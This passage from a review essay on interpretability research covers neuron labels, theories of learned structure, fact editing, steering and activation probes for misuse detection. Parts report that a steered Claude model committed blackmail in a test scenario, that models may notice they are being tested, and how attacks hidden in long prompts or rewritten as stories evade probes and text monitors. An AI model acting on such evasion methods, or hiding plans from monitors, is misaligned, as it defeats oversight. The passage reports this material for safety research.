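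The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from an OpenAI researcher who called it a "major moment in scientific history". *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

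### How many neurons a single token needs

In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. It also compares neurons with random directions, which addresses a common complaint about such studies.

Their evidence for sparsity comes from a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called "experts". They kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They left intact one expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when this expert is included.

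Using the same 2.9% limit, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold. The other families of ordinary, "dense" models followed the same pattern:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
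|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results do not refute Cammarata's 90%, because a model can use many neurons that each have one clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the labels. But the counts affect how much work remains. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, a complete account of one token would include about 8,600 neurons that were not understood.

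Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of Cammarata's case with a different measure, which considers what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

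### What the two percentages measure

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% estimate different quantities. Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable function, while Hilton's figure concerns the workings of whole models, which also depend on how neurons combine, how attention moves information, and what the model does in untested situations. A label such as "detects the *Titanic*" does not explain how the earlier layers recognise the ship or how later ones use the result.

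Labels also become less reliable in combination. If each label is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, an explanation that needs ten correct labels has only a 35% chance of having them all right. If each label is right 97% of the time, the chance is 74%. ARC's goal is even harder, because estimating rare failures requires accounting for the interactions that produce them. Researchers could label nearly every neuron and still understand very little by that standard, so both percentages could be roughly right.

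Potts objected that the essay is a hunch and that it makes the underlying problems no easier. The November studies partly address the first objection with measurements that other people can repeat. The second is about usefulness, which researchers can test against simpler methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons they had selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. This is an advantage when no labelled data exists, but it falls well short of solving the problems Hilton has in mind.

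The result of a check also depends on which text is used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted to reverse-engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron might predict its activity on almost all ordinary text but miss the unusual prompt that leads to such behaviour. The description's average score on ordinary text would hardly change, even if the missed case mattered most for safety.

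## How findings feed into a theory of deep learning

Researchers could better predict how a network will behave on unusual prompts if they knew why training produced the structures they find. A theory would derive those structures from the data, the network's design and the training rule, all of which are known before training starts. Researchers could also use it to work out when to expect a given structure.

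### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. In physics, mechanics is the study of how forces move objects through space. In training, the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight, takes the place of the force and moves the network's weights through the space of possible weights. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to become the physics of deep learning, predicting overall quantities such as the loss, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology, describing particular features and circuits.

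One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose that near the bottom of a valley the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $\kappa$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to

$$x - \eta\kappa x = (1 - \eta\kappa)\,x.$$

If the curvature $\kappa$ is above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. Starting from 1, gradient descent moves to −0.5 and then 0.25 if the curvature is 15, but to −1.5 and then 2.25 if it is 25. When typical networks train on their whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises at first and then stays close to $2/\eta$. It stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards less curved regions. Theorists do not yet have a quantitative explanation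 of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

Besides the steam engine, Simon and colleagues cite the aeroplane, which people developed largely by trial and error and which then motivated the theory of aerodynamics. They also point out that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm found their laws as regularities in data before anyone could derive them. Deep learning has similar regularities, such as the scaling laws by which a model's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict the exponents of these laws in advance, so they lack a derivation like the one Newton gave for Kepler's laws.

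These examples show that a technology can come before its theory, but not that a theory always follows. Deep learning is easier to study than early physics was in that the people who train a network already know its "equations of motion" and can record every weight. It is harder because the structure inside a network depends on the details of its data, whereas thermodynamics is simple partly because the details of a gas hardly matter. There is no good theory of what text or images are like, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

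Simon and colleagues draw a closer comparison with evolution. They expect researchers to explain a circuit by how training produced it, as biologists explain an organ by how it evolved. Researchers can also repeat training with different data, whereas biologists can rarely rerun evolution.

### Why a network that adds learns waves

The waves in networks that add modulo a prime number were first an observation. Later in 2023, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived them for a simpler network, which has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $c$ is a possible answer, each neuron adds

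$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the score of $c$. The network learns a separate $u$, $v$ and $w$ for every number.

The derivation relies on the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the sum where this difference is smallest. Doubling every weight makes the margin eight times larger without improving any answer, so margins should be compared with the total size of the weights held fixed. By an earlier theorem, if training penalises large weights very slightly and finds the best solution, that solution has the largest possible margin for weights of that total size. One can therefore predict what the network will look like by finding the weights that maximise the margin.

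Any list of weights with one entry per number is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Let $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ be the strengths of frequency $k$ in a neuron's three lists. If the waves line up as well as possible, the neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_k U_k V_k W_k, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_k \left(U_k^2 + V_k^2 + W_k^2\right) = 1.$$

A neuron does better by concentrating on one frequency, because the three strengths multiply. Such a neuron has three strengths of 0.58, with a product of 0.19. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies has strengths of 0.41, and its two products add up to only 0.14. Morwani and colleagues prove that in the best network every neuron uses a single frequency.

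They also prove that the network as a whole uses every frequency, of which there are 56 for addition modulo 113. If all 56 count equally, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. With only the five frequencies in the earlier example, the best wrong answer scored about half as much as the right one.

In experiments, the simple networks approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. When the researchers used ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on large weights, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the sum of a neuron's squared weights. The same method predicted the features of networks that learn to combine permutations of up to five objects.

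The theorem explains the waves better than it explains the original transformer, which used five frequencies rather than 56. That network had attention and a different kind of neuron, and was trained on only part of the data, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The theorem also describes the best solution but does not prove that training will reach it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work in general and tries to derive the choice of frequencies from the statistics of the training data, using the largest terms in the gradient. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a similar network in which the frequencies appear one at a time.

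### How an induction head forms

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, prompted theorists to build models small enough to analyse step by step. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of 256 characters in which most characters followed each other as often as they do in Shakespeare, but a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a partner chosen at random for that sequence. A network could predict the partner only by looking back at what had followed the trigger earlier. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted the partners with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

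Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a memory for pairs of vectors. To store the rule that input $u_i$ should lead to output $v_i$, training adds the product of the two vectors to the matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i\, u_i^{\top}.$$

Since random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ gives roughly $v_i$ and very little of the other outputs. An induction head needs three such memories. Two are for attention, one in each of its two layers, and the third is an output matrix that turns the token it finds into a prediction.

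Training builds these parts in the reverse of the order the finished circuit uses them. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the whole sequence. When a trigger repeats and the network has to predict its partner, that partner has already appeared in the sequence, while other characters are no more common than usual. The output matrix can therefore learn to raise the predicted probability of any character it receives. Attending to the right character then improves the prediction, so the second layer's attention can start to learn, followed by the first layer's.

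To test this order, the researchers froze different parts for the first 300 training steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs, but the output matrix could learn by itself. They also proved that three training steps, one for each matrix, are enough in an idealised version with unlimited data. Learning was slower when there were fewer triggers, when they were rare, and when they changed from sequence to sequence.

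*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) addresses why induction heads form. It proves that a simplified two-layer transformer learns which earlier token each token depends on. The gradient for the attention weights reflects how informative tokens are about each other, and its largest entries correspond to direct dependencies. This is because if A influences C only through B, C can't contain more information about A than about B. If each token depends only on the one before it, and the rules for that dependence change between sequences, the transformer learns an induction head.

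In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced, in a minimal attention-only network, the earlier finding that in-context learning depends on how items are distributed in the training data. Reddy also described an induction head with just three parameters. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, induction heads emerge later when contexts are longer.

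These results give conditions under which induction heads should form earlier or later in training, but they can't be used to calculate when the heads will appear in a network trained on ordinary text. This is because Bietti and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed at random values, whereas a language model learns its embeddings along with its other weights.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a more general attempt to explain why training moves from one kind of solution to another. It builds on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and is the source of the complexity measure that some developmental researchers track. That measure, the learning coefficient, is low if many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. For a solution with average loss $L$ and learning coefficient $c$, the theory compares solutions by

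$$F \approx nL + c \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and a lower $F$ is better. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more exact one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The crude solution wins until there are about 43,000 examples, and then the exact one does. A sudden change in a network could be a switch of this kind.

The formula describes an ideal learner that uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Real training follows a single path, so the theory may not account for which settings that path makes easy or hard to reach. Simon and colleagues regard this line of work as another route to their own goal.

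### Why the months form a circle

Several language models represent the months on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often the names of months occur near each other. They work with word embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and learn one fixed vector per word. If $P_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ is how often $i$ and $j$ occur close together, training gives the words vectors whose dot products are roughly

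$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}.$$

This is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often.

Now suppose that for two months, $M$ depends only on the number of months $d$ between them, counted the shorter way round the year. January and February then have the same value, $C(1)$, as December and January. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take a wave that goes round the year $k$ times, with the value $\cos\theta m$ at month $m$, where $\theta = 30^\circ \times k$. To multiply the matrix $M$ by this wave, we add up the wave's values at all twelve months, each weighted by $C(d)$. The months $d$ before and $d$ after $m$ have the same weight, and

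$$\cos\theta(m+d) + \cos\theta(m-d) = 2\cos\theta d\,\cos\theta m.$$

Every term is therefore a multiple of $\cos\theta m$, so the matrix returns the same wave multiplied by a constant:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{11} M_{mn}\cos\theta n = \mu_k \cos\theta m, \qquad \mu_k = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos\theta d + C(6)\cos 6\theta.$$

The same holds for the sine. Waves that the matrix only rescales are the natural axes for the embeddings, and each wave's constant determines how much room it gets. For $k$ from 1 to 5, the coordinates of month $m$ are

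$$\sqrt{\mu_k/6}\;\bigl(\cos\theta m,\ \sin\theta m\bigr).$$

For $k = 1$ this is a circle with the months in order, 30 degrees apart.

Whether that circle stands out depends on $C$. If $C(0)$ is 1 and the value halves with every further month, then $\mu_1$ is 1.98, $\mu_2$ is 0.98, $\mu_3$ is 0.61 and the rest are below 0.5. (The constant for $k = 0$ is larger, but that wave is the same for every month and disappears when researchers subtract the average.) A plot of the two most important directions then shows the first circle, and adding a third direction bends it into a saddle. But if any two different months were equally likely to occur together, all the constants from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_6$ would be equal and no circle would stand out. The theory thus predicts a circle when the words form a cycle and neighbours in the cycle occur together more often than distant words.

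Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia text. The distance between two months in the calendar accounted for 87% of the variation in how often they occurred together, and neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart. The word "may" needed special treatment because it is usually a verb.

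In another test, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level of chance. This removed the data that the derivation uses, but the months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but number words were not. The circle therefore reflects seasonal patterns across the vocabulary and does not depend on a few sentences that list the months.

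Concepts that don't wrap around should form open curves. The years from 1700 to 2020 do, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, shifting all chords up or down hardly changes how often they occur together. From this symmetry, they predicted where the 24 major and minor chords would lie in the embeddings. The average similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

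The proofs apply to word embeddings, and for language models the evidence is only that similar shapes appear. Still, if the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle, finding a circle of months in a model doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate. This fits the earlier findings that GPT-2 has a circle but fails most questions about weekdays, and that Llama 3.1 8B works out months by ordinary addition.

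### A shape that theorists predicted first

In the cases so far, researchers saw a structure and theorists then explained it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, predicted a shape before anyone had looked for it. They trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. An observer who knows the process but sees only its tokens can't be sure which state the process is in, so the best they can do is keep a probability for each state and update all three after every token.

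For example, the observer might begin with a probability of one third for each state. If state 1 produces the token A 80% of the time and the other two each produce it 10% of the time, seeing A changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so each sequence of tokens leads to one point. For the process in the study, called Mess3, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next token would contain this fractal.

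The tiny network had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The researchers recorded the stream for every possible input and looked for a two-dimensional projection of it that matched the calculated probabilities. The projection they found closely resembled the fractal, and the match was better when the network's loss was lower.

Researchers could hardly have arrived at such an intricate pattern by adjusting an explanation afterwards. But part of the result is less surprising than it looks, because any accurate network has to represent the probabilities of the next token, and with three states and three tokens, those probabilities largely determine the observer's beliefs. Shai and colleagues also ran a harder test, using a process in which two different beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. They found that the network represented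 the two beliefs differently. Neither experiment shows that a large language model tracks beliefs in this way, because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that produces human text.

### Four assumptions that a theory could test

Simon and colleagues name four assumptions behind much interpretability research: linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality. They hope a theory will establish when each one holds. The solved cases already provide some evidence about this.

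The circle of months is an exception to linear representability, the assumption that features correspond to directions, but Karkada and colleagues can explain why linear probes still work so well. A few slow waves can add up to nearly a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from them even though the years lie on a curve. With $r$ dimensions, the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as $1/r$ for a one-dimensional concept such as time and as $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a two-dimensional one such as location on a map. We should therefore expect linear probes to succeed even when a concept has no direction of its own.

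Locality means that a feature or circuit belongs to particular parts of the network. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, each matrix stores one kind of association, as locality requires, but they had simplified the network to give each matrix a clear role. Larger networks have backup heads, and some of their operations are spread across several heads.

Sparsity means that each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The best network for addition modulo a prime is not sparse, because it uses every frequency for every sum. Sparsity is more plausible for language, and a theory might make this precise by relating the sparsity of a network's features to that of its data.

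Compositionality means that complicated computations consist of simpler, separate ones. An induction head is an example because it combines two heads with different jobs. But the separation was not perfect even in the simplified transformer. Late in training, the part that had learned ordinary character pairs seemed to start also using the induction head's output, and both parts moved slightly away from the roles the researchers had assigned them.

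### Objections to the project

Nearly all the proofs concern tiny or artificial models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful. For example, theorists worked out how to choose settings such as the learning rate on a small model and carry them over to a large one. This is good evidence that theory has practical value, but it concerns how to train a model rather than what the model represents. The work on months is more relevant here, because a theory of word embeddings predicted shapes that also appear in a model with two billion parameters.

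Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They hope that theory will give it exact definitions and that interpretability will give theorists specific phenomena to explain. This has worked best when the observations were already numerical. Theorists could derive the waves and the circle because researchers had measured frequencies and angles, whereas a feature labelled "sarcasm" gives them much less to derive.

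A deeper objection is that meaning is hard to express mathematically. Simon and colleagues largely concede this, and invite sceptics to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using pixel values. They propose that theory explain how learning works and interpretability explain what a network has learned. This division is reasonable, and the work on months by Karkada and colleagues shows that it can be productive. They didn't need to define a month, but they had to choose the twelve words and put them in order, so a theory that depends on such choices can't discover an unfamiliar concept by itself.

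Finally, AI systems may produce the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues give three replies: theory is already useful, progress will probably come from people and AI working together, and people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The second is an uncertain forecast, since AI systems now do proofs and small experiments well. The third is the strongest because it applies no matter who finds the theory, but it also means that a correct theory isn't enough. A correct derivation too long for anyone to follow would still predict what a network will learn, but it would not help people check the systems that produced it.

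## How findings help to control models

People can control a model without knowing how it works, by rewriting its prompt, training it on better examples, or having a second model read what it writes. Interpretability helps with control only if it works better than these methods, or as well for less money. So far, that has depended on whether people want to change a model's behaviour, monitor it, shape its training, or explain something it has already done.

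### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. For example, a developer might use it to correct a model that still names a company's former chief executive as the current one. The obvious approach is to find the weights that store the fact and change them.

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to try to locate a fact inside a model. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and note which of them raise the probability of "Seattle" again.

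An editing method called ROME then changes one weight matrix in one MLP. It treats the matrix $W$ as a memory in which a vector $k$ for the Space Needle retrieves a vector $Wk$ with information about it. In simplified form, the edit that makes $k$ retrieve a new vector $v^*$ is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, and any input perpendicular to $k$ gives the same output as before. The real method also uses statistics about other subjects to limit unwanted changes to the model's outputs for them.

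Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best place to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and replaced each with a false one. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, even though tracing had located many of the facts well away from that layer. Edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved more than 96%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), although it should have been positive if location mattered. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

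Nearly all the edits worked, so there was little variation in success for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success slightly on that task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

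Tracing may still give the right locations. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer may outweigh what another layer contributes. Someone who only wants to change a fact can try each layer and keep the one that works best.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering has an even simpler competitor, which is to ask the model for the behaviour in words. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tried to make two small Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score was

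$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the three ratings was 0. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 1.5, while an answer that repeats "bridge" and ignores the instruction scores 0.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
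|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to steer. The linear probe was almost the best detector, but its direction was nearly useless for steering. As with facts, a place where researchers can read a concept may not be a good place to change it. Access to the model's internals helped little even with detection, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

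Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable defence of steering as a scientific tool, but it doesn't help a developer choose a method, because the models she uses will have had the same training.

### Choosing features by what they affect

SAE features did badly in AxBench partly because the researchers chose them using labels that mainly describe what activates a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags people had given to posts on question-and-answer sites, and kept only the features that had a measurable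 effect on the output. These features performed almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported another way to choose a feature, which is to look at the later features it connects to. In one example, two features with similar labels are both active on the word "green". When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connects to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

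To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that steered the model. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the later connections. This is a modest improvement on a small sample, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

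The team then applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Most of these features connected to others about discussing desperation, but one connected to features about acting on it. Only that one made the model commit blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. The method could save a lot of time for an auditor who has dozens of similar features to examine.

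### Steering in 2026

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for a reason why prompting works better. They compared a model's activations on the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation:

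$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\top}h + b)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ the overall strength. The researchers train $v$, $w$ and $b$ to imitate the effect of a successful prompt. The best versions beat other steering methods and compared favourably with prompting, on AxBench and in giving a model personality traits. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beats prompting on three benchmarks, though not on AxBench.

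These scores leave out most side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. It measures how strongly the models expressed each concept, as well as changes in their knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Every steering method that beat prompting on concept expression also caused greater side effects overall. For instance, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 after rescaling.

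Steering vectors also transfer poorly between tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 of them and found that many had a much weaker effect when the model had to summarise texts or write emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the intended traits further and made the writing less coherent.

A prompt is still the sensible first choice for giving a model a topic or a tone. Steering has a stronger case when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wanted to see how the model would behave if it were less aware of being tested, but telling it to forget about tests would have reminded it of them. They instead subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, which left the prompt unchanged. Benchmarks made of everyday concepts don't measure this advantage.

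### Probes for Gemini

Probes are more widely used in practice than steering. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind used their findings when it added probes to its Gemini products. A probe turns the activation at each token into a score, combines these into one score for the prompt, and raises an alarm if that score is above a threshold. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which can double the cost of running the service. Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a few small calculations per token.

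Combining the scores is difficult because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request in harmless code. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and the other 900,000 tokens score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so it doesn't reveal the attack. The highest score, 5, does reveal it, but if each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will cause a false alarm about 59% of the time.

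The researchers settled on a compromise. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

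All three had trained only on shorter prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues calculated an error rate in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The preferred probe had an error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text of the prompts, had 2.04%, and the smaller Flash Lite had 3.71%. The probe was slightly worse than Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower estimated error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In this setup, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash.

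Both methods missed many attacks when the attacks changed form. After Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as parts of a story, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%. In conversations that became malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26.25% and Flash missed 13.51%. The probe did better against a list of published jailbreaks, missing 2.41% compared with 8.74% for Flash. Testing only against published jailbreaks would therefore have made the probe look much more reliable than it was.

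### Monitoring an agent as it works

A more recent probe was more accurate than text monitors and also needed less computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built it for Beam, a Reflection AI model that can work as an agent. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a small running memory, so each token's score also reflects earlier parts of the session. The researchers set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in one set of data. In new sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

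The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe had trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model that gave one quick judgement per passage. Language models produced those labels by reading each passage and working through a long series of questions about it. The evidence of harm was therefore in the text, and the probe learned to apply the labelling models' standards quickly and with little computation.

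Text monitors still detected more isolated harmful requests when the limit on false alarms was strict. The three text monitors, which judged whole sessions instead of single tokens, each raised false alarms in at most 0.09% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded without being noticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker did not know about the probe and could not adapt to it, so this is probably a best case.

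Text monitors depend on what a model writes, and the written reasoning of recent models has become less informative. This is increasing demand for tools that read a model's activations, which must contain any plan the model doesn't write down.

The results so far don't show that a probe would find such a plan. In both studies the harm came from users' requests, which anyone could read. Training a probe to detect hidden plans would require reliable examples, and people can't label those examples by reading transcripts. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work against a model that tries to evade it.

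Both teams' success is good evidence that access to activations is valuable. It provides little evidence about the value of understanding circuits, because neither team needed to know how its model represents a cyberattack.

### Preventing a trait during training

Developers can also use internal directions during training. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. To find a vector, they prompt the model to show the trait and to avoid it, then take the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

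The simplest use is to subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Preventative steering does the opposite, adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose some training data contains flattering answers, which the model could reproduce best with a strength of 5 along the sycophancy direction. The model's own strength is 2, so ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply the missing 3. If researchers add 3 to the activations during training, the weights no longer need to supply it. The strength should return to about 2 when they remove the vector.

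*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that steering a finished model can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests, even when it changes the intended trait. Researchers had not directly examined whether steering during training also has this effect. Less sycophancy alone would not make steering during training a success, so a fair test would measure refusals too. It would also include the simpler option of removing flattering answers from the training data.

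### Training a model to reflect when interrupted

Counterfactual reflection training grew out of the J-lens experiments, which suggested that a model reasons silently with representations of words it might say. If so, changing what the model would say about a situation should also change how it reasons in that situation, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

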